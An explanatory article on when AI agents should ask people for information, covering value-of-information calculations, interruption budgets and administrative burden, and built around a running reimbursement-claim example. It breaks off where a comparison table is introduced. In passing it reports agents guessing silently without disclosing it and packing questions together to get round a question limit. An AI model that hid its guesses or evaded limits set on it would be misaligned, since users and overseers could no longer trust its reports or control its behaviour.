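# Training AI agents to minimise the burden their information requests place on people

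## What information requests are and what they cost the people who answer

An AI agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, such as a database search, an email account or a payment system, so that it can carry out tasks. Agents often need a preference, fact, permission or document that only a person can supply. A message in which an agent asks a person for any of these is an information request, and the person who receives it is the respondent. Answering takes time and effort, and it can also cost money, reduce the respondent's privacy or cause worry. Anyone who trains an agent therefore has to decide, deliberately or by default, when it should ask.

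For example, a claimant might ask an organisation to reimburse a $200 expense that its rules cover. Her form gives the date, the seller and the amount, but the file doesn't contain the receipt required by the rules. The agent handling the claim works for the organisation, which is its principal (the person or body an agent acts for). The agent can pay the claim, refuse it, search records the organisation already holds, such as card charges or old correspondence, where the purchase may or may not appear, or write to the claimant and ask for proof.

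The case is invented but ordinary. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Follow-Up Effect* that companies increasingly let language models approve or deny refunds and insurance claims. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that have handled Australian claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for spoiled food since July 2025. One agent checks the customer's policy and another checks whether bad weather struck at the right time, so the customer presumably does not have to prove that there was a storm. A human makes the payment decision. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, processing time for these claims fell from around seven days to less than one, and possible rejections go to experienced staff. Oracle's *Expenses Agent*, a product for employers, is closer still to the $200 claim. It matches receipts to card charges,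 and employees supply missing details by email or in an app.

### Clarifications, confirmations and demands for proof

Most research on when agents should ask questions is about clarifications, which are questions about what the respondent means or wants. In the running example of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a user tells an agent to cancel the reservation under a certain name, and the agent's search finds two. The agent can open the second reservation to see whether it fits the request, or ask the user which one to cancel. It may also cancel one and tell the user it was unsure, if the user can still undo the cancellation.

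A confirmation is a request for consent to a step that the agent is ready to take. How often agents ask for one seems to depend heavily on their instructions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. On tasks that change something, agents asked the user for input in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review first, usually for confirmation. They asked in 16% of runs when the user simply told them to act.

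The claimant has already told the organisation that she spent $200. Asking her for the receipt is a verification demand, meaning a request to prove what she has said. It implies that her word is not enough, so it can offend her in a way that a request for clarification rarely does.

The word "verify" can mislead here. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), it means that the agent settles a doubtful fact by retrieving evidence with its tools, and the prompt expressly forbids asking the user. In the $200 claim, this is the records search. Searching the records and demanding proof can both establish whether the purchase took place, but only demanding proof puts the work on the claimant.

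### Who asks whom

When an assistant asks its own user a question, the principal and the respondent are the same person. The user makes the effort to answer, but also gets the better result and can tell the assistant to stop asking.

When several agents share one supervisor, the burden of a question depends partly on what other questions are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe two coding agents that need the same person at the same moment. The first is writing a daily sales report and needs to know in which time zone a day begins and ends. The second is programming a checkout and needs to know whether customers may use a coupon on top of a loyalty discount. Both have stopped work. Their mathematical model of such cases counts the interruption to the supervisor separately from the time it takes to answer. A question can also hold up other questions.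 If the first agent could have found the time zone in old reports, its question may delay one that only the supervisor can settle.

In the $200 claim, an institution's agent requests information from a claimant. Their interests differ because the institution gets the assurance while the claimant does the work. She can't easily ignore the request, since she may lose the money if she doesn't reply.

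Outsiders, who have applied for nothing, can ignore a request more safely, but they also have less to gain from answering. In March 2026 an entrepreneur, Matt Cortland, had a voice agent named Rachel make more than 3,000 calls to pubs across Ireland to ask the price of a pint of Guinness. *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders* (Angelo, 2026) reports Cortland's impression that most of the people who picked up did not realise they were talking to an AI. Each call took little of any one bartender's time, but the calls took considerable time in total, almost none of it from Cortland, who could never have made so many himself.

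### What answering costs

Scholars of public administration studied the burden of answering information requests well before AI agents existed. They use the term "administrative burden" for the costs that people bear in dealing with an institution. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides these into learning, compliance and psychological costs, and *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) still uses that division. The scholars developed it for public benefits such as health insurance and food assistance, but it also applies elsewhere. Martin, Delaney and Doyle count switching insurers and returning goods among the everyday processes that impose such costs.

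Learning costs come from finding out what the institution offers and what it requires. The claimant has to discover that the rules call for a receipt, whether a card statement will do instead, where to send it and by when. An agent that writes "please provide supporting documentation" leaves her to work all of this out. Naming two acceptable documents and a deadline in the request spares her most of that work.

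Compliance costs are the time, effort and money spent doing what the institution asks. If the claimant has lost the receipt, she may have to ring the shop for a duplicate, or download a statement, black out the unrelated lines and upload the file. Moynihan and colleagues found the strongest evidence of harm from these costs. In one survey of people who did not take part in the US food stamp programme, 40% emphasised the paperwork.

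Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the sense of losing control over one's own affairs. The claimant may worry about the $200, or resent the suggestion that she made the purchase up. Baekgaard, Martin and Petersen (2025), in *Experiences of Administrative Burden in Context*, surveyed 10,106 people in Denmark, Mexico, South Korea, the UK and the US and were surprised to find that respondents associated administrative tasks with more positive than negative feeling. A designer therefore cannot assume that every request causes the same amount of distress. Baekgaard and colleagues also note that the three costs overlap in practice. A confusing request, for example, takes longer to understand and satisfy, and is more annoying.

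Intrusiveness is a psychological cost in this scheme. Moynihan and colleagues give the example of welfare claimants who must answer questions about their sexual behaviour or the income of the people they live with, and who see the information as private and unnecessary. A card statement is intrusive on a smaller scale, because it shows the $200 purchase next to a month of others, perhaps at a pharmacy or a clinic. The harm is more than a feeling, because once the organisation holds the statement, someone can leak or misuse it, whether or not the claimant felt uneasy when she sent it. If "burden" is to cover everything a request imposes on the respondent, it has to include the loss of privacy itself.

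US federal law defines burden more narrowly. Its definition, reproduced in *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (Moynihan and Hybschmann, 2025), covers the time, effort and money people spend providing information to a federal agency. It doesn't mention stress or privacy, although guidance from 2022 encourages agencies to measure learning and psychological costs too.

Moynihan and colleagues expect burdens to serve legitimate purposes often, and an organisation that paid every claim on trust would pay some false ones. Someone has to establish the facts, but the institution largely decides who. Under Governor Tommy Thompson, Wisconsin told staff in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, to seek verification data themselves before denying help to a client who could not provide it. The state also prohibited them from asking for data that the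 rules did not require. An agent that searches the card records before it writes to the claimant similarly shifts work from the claimant to the institution. Webb, in *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, a post from the UK government's AI team, hopes that agents might one day take on all three costs for citizens, but an agent working for the institution can just as easily add to them.

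### How an agent learns to ask

An agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction to a tool, software carries it out, the result comes back as text, and the model chooses its next step. A question to a person can be one of these instructions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when clarifications help on long tasks, gives its agents a tool called "ask_user" that takes a question and some optional context. A database search has much the same form, and nothing in the tool's definition shows that a question takes up a person's time rather than a server's.

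Developers can teach the difference through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The agent learns to limit only what lowers its reward. If the reward for the $200 claim depended only on whether the decision was correct, the agent would have little reason not to demand a receipt, even if its doubt was slight.

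A reward that penalises costs may still not directly count the effort of the person answering the agent's questions. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan, describes training a customer-service agent for food delivery. The reward combined the customer's satisfaction at the end, good conduct by the agent at each turn, and a penalty for expensive decisions such as compensation. The penalty protects the company's budget, but no term measures the customer's effort, which affects the reward only if it lowers the other scores.

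The customer in that training is also a language model. Developers simulate the customer because reinforcement learning needs far more practice conversations than they could reasonably ask people to take part in. Gao and colleagues gave their simulated user varied personalities, some more forthcoming than others, and had it rate its own satisfaction. The simulated user in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* is much simpler and answers the agent's questions with exactly the details that the researchers had removed from the task. Real claimants lose receipts and misread questions. Some give up on money they are owed because of what the institution requires of them, which is known as abandonment. An agent that has practised only with a tireless and perfectly informed respondent may not encounter any of these problems until it is used with the public.

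### The dilemma, and four answers to it

If an agent does not ask about the missing receipt, it may reimburse a purchase that never happened or refuse a real one. Asking may make the claimant search for the receipt when the card records already show the charge, and an honest claimant may give up on the claim. Which risk is worse depends on how likely the claim is to be false and how much harm each mistake would do.

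Current agents have both problems. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that use websites while receiving first-person images of the user's surroundings, reviewed 78 runs in which the agent ended with the right result. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent picked one, and the agent had received an answer that settled the matter in only three. This is silent guessing, which means filling in a missing fact without asking, checking or saying so. Because all 78 runs counted as successes, the success rate alone would not have revealed the guessing.

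In *PersonaCUABench*, agents rarely asked clarifying questions, and the questions they did ask were often poor. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked one in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been sensible double-checking, but the rest are hard to defend. Even a relevant question can fail to help. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024.

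People who work on this problem hold four different views about when an agent should ask for information and what it should ask for. The first is that it should ask only when the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that asking is worth less when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. Others want the agent to act first and ask within a strict limit, similar to a prompt from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) that allows one concise question at a time, no repeats, and nothing that tools could retrieve. A third group thinks that agents ask too little, and can cite *AM-Bench* (2026), where agents made few requests even when the limits on what they were allowed to do were unclear. The fourth view, from law and public administration,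 is that an institution should ask only for what its decision requires. A White House office applies a similar standard to federal forms under the US Paperwork Reduction Act.

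## The view that each request should be weighed by its expected value

People who hold the first view weigh the time and effort a question takes from the respondent against the chance that the answer will help the agent make a better decision.

### The net value of a question

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces the underlying theory to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The theory starts from the premise that an answer helps a decision only if it could change that decision. If the organisation will pay the $200 claim whatever the claimant sends, the receipt has no value for the decision, and she shouldn't have to look for it.

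To value a question, the agent compares two situations. In one, it takes the best action it can now. In the other, it hears the answer first and then takes the best action in light of it. Since it doesn't yet know the answer, it averages over the possible answers according to how likely each one is. The net value of the question is then:

*expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now − cost of asking*

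Utility is any score for how good an outcome is, such as a dollar amount. The first two terms together give the value of information. The agent should ask a question if its net value is positive, and if several questions qualify, it should choose the one with the highest net value.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question. An agent may not know whether a claimant spent $200 on a chair or a printer, but if the rules cover both, the answer can't affect the payment. Even a small doubt can justify a question if a mistake would be very expensive.

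Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to office software. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar, but a user who does want the calendar would rather get it without a question first. The program should therefore do nothing below one probability threshold, go ahead above a second, higher one, and ask in between.

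The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar does more harm, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves, or just set the two thresholds. They could also ignore a question, which then disappeared after a while.

The same reasoning applies to delay. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, weighed the disruption from interrupting a computer user with an alert against the loss from delaying it.

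### The $200 claim worked through

Suppose one claim in ten is invalid, and the agent can't determine which from the organisation's records. If it pays without asking, it wrongly pays $200 one time in ten, an average loss of $20 per claim. Refusing without asking would be far worse, since nine claims in ten are valid.

Now suppose that a demand for the receipt takes half an hour, worth $14.50 at $29 an hour. If every valid claimant sends the receipt and no invalid claimant can, asking prevents the whole $20 loss. The net value is $5.50, so the agent should ask.

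But some people with valid claims will give up if asked. If 15% of them do, the organisation wrongly withholds $200 from each. Since nine in ten claims are valid, this adds an average of $27 per claim to the cost of asking. That brings the cost to $41.50, so the agent should pay the claim without asking. The 15% is an assumption, though eligible people do drop out of public programmes when asked for proof.

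The table gives the average loss per claim for other shares of invalid claims.

| Share of claims that are invalid | Pay without asking | Ask, nobody gives up | Ask, 15% of valid claimants give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10.00 | $14.50 | $43.00 |
| 10% | $20.00 | $14.50 | $41.50 |
| 20% | $40.00 | $14.50 | $38.50 |
| 30% | $60.00 | $14.50 | $35.50 |

Asking becomes worthwhile when about 7% of claims are invalid, or about 19% if the abandonment rate is 15% rather than zero. As in LookOut, there is also an upper threshold. When more than about 91% of claims of a given type are invalid, refusing without asking has the lowest average loss, although few people would think it fair to claimants with valid claims.

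The conclusion is quite sensitive to abandonment. If one claim in ten is invalid, asking stops being worthwhile once about 3% of valid claimants give up. If 15% give up, even a demand that took no time would lose money, because it would prevent $20 of wrong payments but cause $27 of wrong refusals.

This last result is compatible with the theory's principle that free information never hurts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes a proof of that principle, but the proof assumes that a question changes only what the agent knows and leaves the available actions and their results as they were. Abandonment breaks this assumption, because the demand for a receipt also changes what happens to the claimant.

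The $27 also depends on a rule that the agent pays only claims with a receipt. Of 200 claims, 180 are valid, but 27 of those claimants give up without sending a receipt. The 20 invalid claims also arrive without one. More than half of these 47 claims are valid, so an agent that only minimised expected losses would pay them all. It would then be paying every claim regardless of the receipt, so it should not have asked for one.

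These figures depend on two further assumptions. The first is that a receipt proves a claim is valid. If some people can forge receipts, asking for one catches fewer invalid claims and is worth less. The second is that wrongly refusing a valid claim does $200 of harm, the same as wrongly paying an invalid one. The harm may be much greater for a claimant who needs the money for rent, which would also make asking less worthwhile.

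### Estimating the value with a language model

An organisation can count how many of its past claims were invalid. When a user tells an assistant to book a flight to London, there may be no records from which to calculate how likely this user is to want a morning departure. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a language model to supply the missing probabilities. Their method requires no training, and works as follows:

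1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, or each state the user might be in.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts what the user would answer if each possibility were true. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from the first step gives the likelihood of each answer.
4. It adds each hypothetical answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
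5. The program works out the best action under each new set of probabilities, averages the results, and subtracts both the utility of acting now and the cost of the question.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested this in four domains. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the second, it had to choose among 15 diseases based on real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct choice earned 10 points. In the third, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. The fourth was a shopping benchmark, and the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from its requests.

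They compared the method with four other agents: one that never asked, one that asked a fixed number of questions, one simply prompted to ask when unsure, and one that asked until its stated confidence reached a set level. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind today's best.

The first two domains show why stakes matter. In one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident after nine questions that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome, and it was wrong. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped there. The agent using the value calculation continued, because another question had an estimated value of 0.70 points and a penalty of 0.05. It stopped after the thirteenth question, when the estimated value had fallen to 0.04, and its diagnosis was then constipation. In an animal game with the same penalty per question, it stopped after eight questions, while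 the confidence rule would have required seventeen.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the baselines and not their own method. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 9.07 on the two guessing tasks combined, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions and 7.84 for the best confidence threshold. On flights it reached a reward of 0.36 with an average of 1.5 questions, where a fixed schedule needed four. There was little to gain from asking in shopping, where the method scored 0.52 at a penalty of 0.05, slightly less than the 0.54 of an agent that never asked.

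The results also got worse as the penalty for each question rose. With Gemini on the guessing tasks, the method beat the best baseline by 0.34 points at a penalty of 0.01 per question and by 1.36 points at 0.05, but lost by 0.90 points at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty should do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks. The model was probably overestimating the value of its questions at high penalties, where each unnecessary question lowered the score most.

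### When the user can correct the agent

Dong and colleagues treat the agent's action as final, but the user can often correct it. Suppose someone asks an assistant who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. The answer depends on the version, so the assistant could ask which one the user means. It could instead name the actor in the 1947 film and let the user correct it if they meant the 1994 remake. The assistant would learn as much from the correction as from an answer to its question, and if the guess is right, the user doesn't have to write anything more.

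*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes a method called REVOIR, which compares the value of acting now with the value of asking first. The value of acting is the reward the agent expects from its first attempt, plus the reward it expects from a second attempt after a correction, minus the burden of the correction. The value of asking is the reward it expects from acting after the answer, minus the burden of reading and answering the question. The agent asks only if asking has the higher value.

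For example, suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the assistant is 70% sure that the user means the 1947 film. Asking reveals which version the user means but subtracts 0.1, so it is worth 0.9. If the user can't correct a wrong answer, answering straight away is worth only 0.7, and the assistant should ask. If the user can correct it, and the correction also subtracts 0.1, answering straight away is worth 0.7 plus 30% of 0.9, or 0.97, and the assistant should do that. If a correction subtracts 0.5, answering straight away is worth only 0.85, and the assistant should ask.

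The experiments used ambiguous factual questions of this kind, with language models simulating the users. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and generous limits on message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when users could not correct its answer. When they could, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. With the tightest limits, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly. The other methods tested with this model asked more questions when corrections were possible, which is hard to justify.

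REVOIR also did well in a household simulation, where an agent had to cook meals that respected preferences the user hadn't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of preferences with roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained for the task, which satisfied 44%.

A variant of REVOIR designed to reduce uncertainty, rather than to improve the answer, asked up to 9 questions on the factual task, but its answers were no better than REVOIR's. This supports the claim that an agent should ask about what matters to the decision, and that reducing uncertainty for its own sake wastes the user's time.

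All of this assumes that users notice mistakes. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction equal to the agent's doubt about its leading interpretation, so the predicted rate of corrections roughly matches the agent's error rate. But a person who asks who played Santa may not be able to tell that the answer is about the wrong film.

A claims agent could misuse the idea more seriously by treating a refusal as correctable because the claimant can appeal. Appealing usually takes much more effort than answering a question, and some people never do it. An agent that counted appeals as easy corrections would refuse doubtful claims and wait to see who complained. The calculation gives a sensible result only if it includes the effort a correction requires of the respondent and the losses of people who don't pursue one.

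### What a question costs and who decides

The burden of asking is the hardest term to estimate. Dong and colleagues assign the same burden to every question and acknowledge that modelling mental effort is an open problem. In the $200 claim, the $14.50 burden is an average that may not match any claimant's. Perhaps half of the claimants have the receipt in their email and face a burden worth $4, while the other half have to contact the shop and face one worth $25. Leaving abandonment aside, the $20 benefit justifies asking the first group but not the second, and the agent can't tell them apart in advance.

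One reply is to ask people what their attention is worth. Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2005) did this in *Bayesphone*, for a program that decided whether a mobile phone should ring during meetings. Users said how many dollars they would pay to avoid a call in different kinds of meeting. Before a meeting, the program could ask whether the user planned to attend, but only if the expected saving from better call handling exceeded the cost of the question. On 100 appointments held back for testing, its models predicted the cost of an interruption correctly 81% of the time and attendance 92% of the time. Only two people, both from the research team, had used the prototype, so it shows little beyond the approach's feasibility. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money someone has, so a system that relied on it could treat poor people's time as less valuable.

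REVOIR uses a simpler measure, based on how many words users say they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. This measure is easy to set, but it misses most of what makes a demand for proof burdensome, since a request like "Please send the receipt" is only four words long.

Another reply is to avoid choosing a cost. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, report the price of attention at which two ways of asking have equal value, so that people who value their attention more or less than this can choose accordingly. For the claim, assuming no abandonment, that price is $20. An organisation that knows its demand costs claimants between $12 and $16 can therefore see that asking is worthwhile, but it would need a better estimate if the cost might be $25.

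The burden of a request can also depend on whether other agents are waiting for answers. Wang and colleagues found that when several agents shared one busy person, coordinating their questions was less of a burden than letting each agent weigh its own.

A deeper difficulty is that whoever builds the agent chooses which losses it counts. In the theory behind REVOIR, the agent and the user have the same reward, so any burden on the user counts against the agent. An insurer's agent and a claimant have no such common interest. Suppose the insurer counts only its own money. Demanding a receipt then saves it $20 in invalid claims and another $27 in valid claims that people abandon, so abandonment now counts as a benefit instead of a loss. As long as handling the receipt costs the insurer less than $47, the agent will now ask for it, whereas under the same formula it previously paid without asking.

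A defender of the view can answer that this is an argument about whose interests should count, and that the formula at least makes that choice visible. Someone who reads the insurer's settings can indeed see that they value the claimant's time at zero, and a regulator could require a different figure. But an institution has little reason to choose a different figure voluntarily, and the calculation doesn't determine what that figure should be.

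### Whether the agent's probabilities are good enough

The calculation also depends on probabilities, which language models can get wrong. Dong and colleagues found the models' confidence reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models follow Bayes' rule, which determines how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. The models generally didn't follow it without reasoning, but they improved drastically when they could reason and run code, and could then even approximate answers that have no exact formula.

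Better arithmetic helps only if the starting figures are right. In the tests where Filbry and colleagues compared models' answers with a correct one, they gave the models the initial probabilities, which a claims agent would have to obtain for itself.

An agent may also estimate a probability well and then fail to act on it. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured errors in estimating probabilities separately from errors in acting on them. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5.5 made no mistakes that led to losses on simple problems. On harder problems, other strong models' losses came mostly from wrong probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the action its probabilities implied only 87–90% of the time, even when the researchers supplied the probabilities. Training a model to state better probabilities didn't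 necessarily improve its decisions.

Sometimes a model's actions are better informed than its stated beliefs. In medical tasks, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' choices revealed relevant information about a patient's diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out. A method that relies on stated probabilities would lose this information, which may be one reason the approach can disappoint in practice. When Zhang and colleagues adapted Dong and colleagues' method for customer service, it did not reduce the demands on users' attention, although their version measured the reduction in uncertainty rather than the expected gain in reward.

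Errors in the agent's estimate of how many claims are invalid matter only when they change its decision. With 15% abandonment, the agent should pay without asking whether it estimates that 5% or 15% of claims are invalid. Larger errors can change the decision, and the loss depends on their direction. If the agent estimates 10% and the truth is 25%, it pays when it should ask and loses an extra $13 per claim. If it estimates 25% and the truth is 10%, it asks when it should pay. The extra loss is then $21.50 per claim, all of it borne by claimants in time and in money they were owed.

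For repeated decisions, an organisation can replace the model's guesses with measurements. It could thoroughly check a random sample of claims to find out how many are invalid, and record how many people stop replying when asked for proof. It would also have to follow up with some of those people to find out whether their claims were valid. The threshold can then be a fixed number that a person has reviewed, as Horvitz allowed in LookOut, and the agent doesn't have to estimate anything for each claim. A personal assistant that faces a new request every time has no such records, so its decisions will be only as good as the model's guesses.

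## The view that agents should act first and ask within a strict limit

Supporters of acting first propose that the agent look up what it can, make a reasonable attempt at the rest, and ask the respondent no more than a small, fixed number of optional questions, called its interruption budget. This rule is simpler than weighing every question, which requires estimates of how likely and how bad each outcome is that the agent often doesn't have.

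For the $200 claim, such an agent would first search the card charges and old correspondence. If it found a $200 charge from the right shop on the right day, it would pay the claim. It would write to the claimant only if the search failed, and with a limit of one question, it would have to choose carefully what to ask.

### The case for acting first

Organisations and users have already recorded much of what an agent needs to know, and the agent can search these records without taking any of the respondent's time. The questions a search can't settle are often minor, such as how long a summary should be. Most people find it easier to say what is wrong with a finished summary than to answer five questions before the agent writes one. The REVOIR calculation favours attempting the task for the same reason, as long as the user can easily correct the result.

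The main argument for a strict limit is that it gives firmer control over how many questions the model asks. A model told to ask sparingly still decides what counts as sparing, whereas a program that counts questions can block any that exceed the limit. The limit works even if the model's probability estimates are poor, and the respondent can know the maximum number of optional questions before the task begins.

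### What developers tell their models

Anthropic adopted part of this view in April 2026, when it added a section on acting and clarifying to the system prompt of its model Claude Opus 4.7. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. According to the new text, reproduced by Simon Willison (2026) in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, people who leave out minor details usually want Claude to make an attempt straight away. Claude should ask first only if it couldn't answer at all without the missing information, as when someone refers to a file they haven't attached. If a tool such as a web search or a calendar might resolve the doubt, Claude should try that before asking.

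Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) collects the prompts for a newer model that Anthropic published on 30 October and 9 November. Those prompts don't include this section, but they do set a numerical limit. Claude should normally ask no more than one question per response, and should attempt even an unclear request before asking for clarification. The October version also introduced a rule that Claude must ask for a child's age and weight when someone wants a dose of non-prescription medicine for the child and gives neither. The November version added that when people want help deciding how to vote but haven't said what they care about, Claude should give them a short, neutral overview first and then ask.

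Anthropic may still use the April rule elsewhere. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company publishes one version of the prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that updates to it don't apply to software that uses Claude through the company's programming interface. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, adds that Claude appears to receive unpublished instructions for particular tools and features. These could well include a rule about trying tools before asking.

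OpenAI takes a similar position on agents in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. It should minimise irreversible actions and avoid unpleasant surprises. That account dates from March, and OpenAI calls the Spec an evolving document, so the details may have changed since.

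### Testing budgets of one, two and three questions

Zhang and colleagues, at Columbia University and Oracle, tested interruption budgets on eight models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3. In three of the four domains, the models worked as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. In the fourth, they bought products online for a shopper. Each model attempted 382 test tasks three times under each set of rules.

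A ninth model, GPT-5.5, played the customers. It began with a general goal and gave details only when the agent asked. A shopper might write "Find me milks & creams" and leave out the dietary requirements, the package size and the highest acceptable price. Shoppers held back about seven such requirements on average.

The budget applied only to optional requests, meaning clarifications, suggestions that invited a reply, and confirmations that no rule required. Exchanges required by company policy, such as checking a customer's identity or getting consent before changing a booking, were exempt. A message that mixed the two counted as optional. Another model sorted the messages and agreed with human labellers 91% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Once an agent had used up its budget, the software blocked further optional questions and instructed it to proceed with the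 information it had, which may mean guessing without saying so.

The exemption would matter a great deal in the $200 claim, because the organisation's rules require a receipt and asking for one would use none of the budget. The budget limits only the questions an agent chooses to ask, so an institution can escape it by writing its demands into policy. In the experiment, agents without a limit sent an average of 2.8 optional requests and 3.4 exempt ones per conversation.

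An agent might also evade the limit by packing several questions into one message, since the budget counts messages. Agents did this somewhat more often with a budget of one, when 64% of optional messages contained more than one question, compared with 53% without a limit. But the number of individual questions still fell by 68%, almost as much as the 70% fall in messages.

### The user-attention cost

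Counting questions treats a useful question and a pointless one as equally burdensome. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each question a score called the user-attention cost:

*cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability ÷ 20) + (1 − value ÷ 10)*

The burden of a conversation is the sum of the burdens of its optional requests. A language model scores each request from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for value. Its input includes the conversation up to the request, but not the reply. A request gets a high value score only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent's tools can't retrieve it, the task needs it, and the user can supply it.

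Suppose a shopper wants a pair of jeans and the agent asks, "Which waist size do you need?" If the judge gives this question 18 for readability and 8 for value, it counts as 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 units. If the agent instead writes, "Kindly advise on the current unit price of the selected variant," the judge might give it 12 for readability and 1 for value, because the wording is stiff and the price is on the product page. That request would count as 1 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.3 units.

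The scale runs only from 1 to 3 units per question. If the claimant needed half an hour to find her receipt, the request would count as at most three times as burdensome as a perfect question she could answer in five seconds. The formula suits short questions about preferences much better than demands for documents.

To test whether the scores match human judgement, Zhang and colleagues showed two professional annotators 120 pairs of conversations. In 60 pairs, both conversations contained the same number of optional questions but differed in cost by at least half a unit. Leaving out ties, the annotators found the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time, plus or minus about ten points. The value score alone did almost as well, at 74%, while the readability score alone reached 57%, which isn't clearly better than chance. These results suggest that pointless questions tire people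 more than clumsily worded ones, although the paired conversations differed little in readability.

Two annotators reading transcripts provide thin evidence about what users experience, because they had no task of their own to interrupt, no documents to find and none of the stress a user might feel. The scores also depend on the choice of judge. On separate pairs of questions, the judge agreed with human annotators about value 90% of the time, while Grok 4.6, given the same instructions, agreed only 77%.

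### What a limit saves and what it loses

Limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively, compared with unlimited asking. The agents kept 86%, 92% and 94% of the task reward, the benchmark's score for completing tasks correctly. Judging by these figures, a limit seems well worth the lost reward.

Agents can complete many tasks without asking optional questions, but a strict limit still lowers their reward. Zhang and colleagues report an average reward of 49.4 out of 100 with unlimited questions and 35.4 with none, so asking added 14 points. Agents kept only 49% of that gain when limited to one question, 71% with two and 80% with three. These shares of the gain are a better guide than the rewards themselves to what users lose under a limit.

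The reductions also shrank, to 38%, 26% and 17%, when the researchers counted each exempt exchange as one unit. A customer who has just confirmed their identity, order number and consent may not notice that the agent skipped one optional question.

Results differed greatly between shopping and the other domains, which the averages don't show. In shopping, an agent limited to a single message kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a shopper can state a size, a colour and a maximum price in one reply. In the three support domains, it kept only 20–35%. A limit of three even increased the burden in shopping by 10% compared with no limit. The limit itself can't cause extra questions, so the increase must come from telling the agent in its prompt that it may ask up to three.

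The questions prevented by a limit of three would have added about 1.8 points of reward per unit of burden, roughly half the average for questions asked without a limit. A user is therefore better off with the limit if they would give up more than about two points of reward to avoid one unit of burden, and otherwise without it.

### Advice and estimates compared with a limit

Zhang and colleagues also tried two methods without a limit. In the first, they used a prompt to tell the agent that every question takes the user's time and that it should ask only if it couldn't proceed without an answer. The second was a gate based on the value of information, adapted from Dong and colleagues. It let the agent ask a clarifying question if the answer was likely to make the agent sufficiently more confident about what the user needed.

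The table compares these with a three-question budget, alone and combined with memory-guided review, which checks each question before the agent sends it. All changes are relative to unlimited asking.

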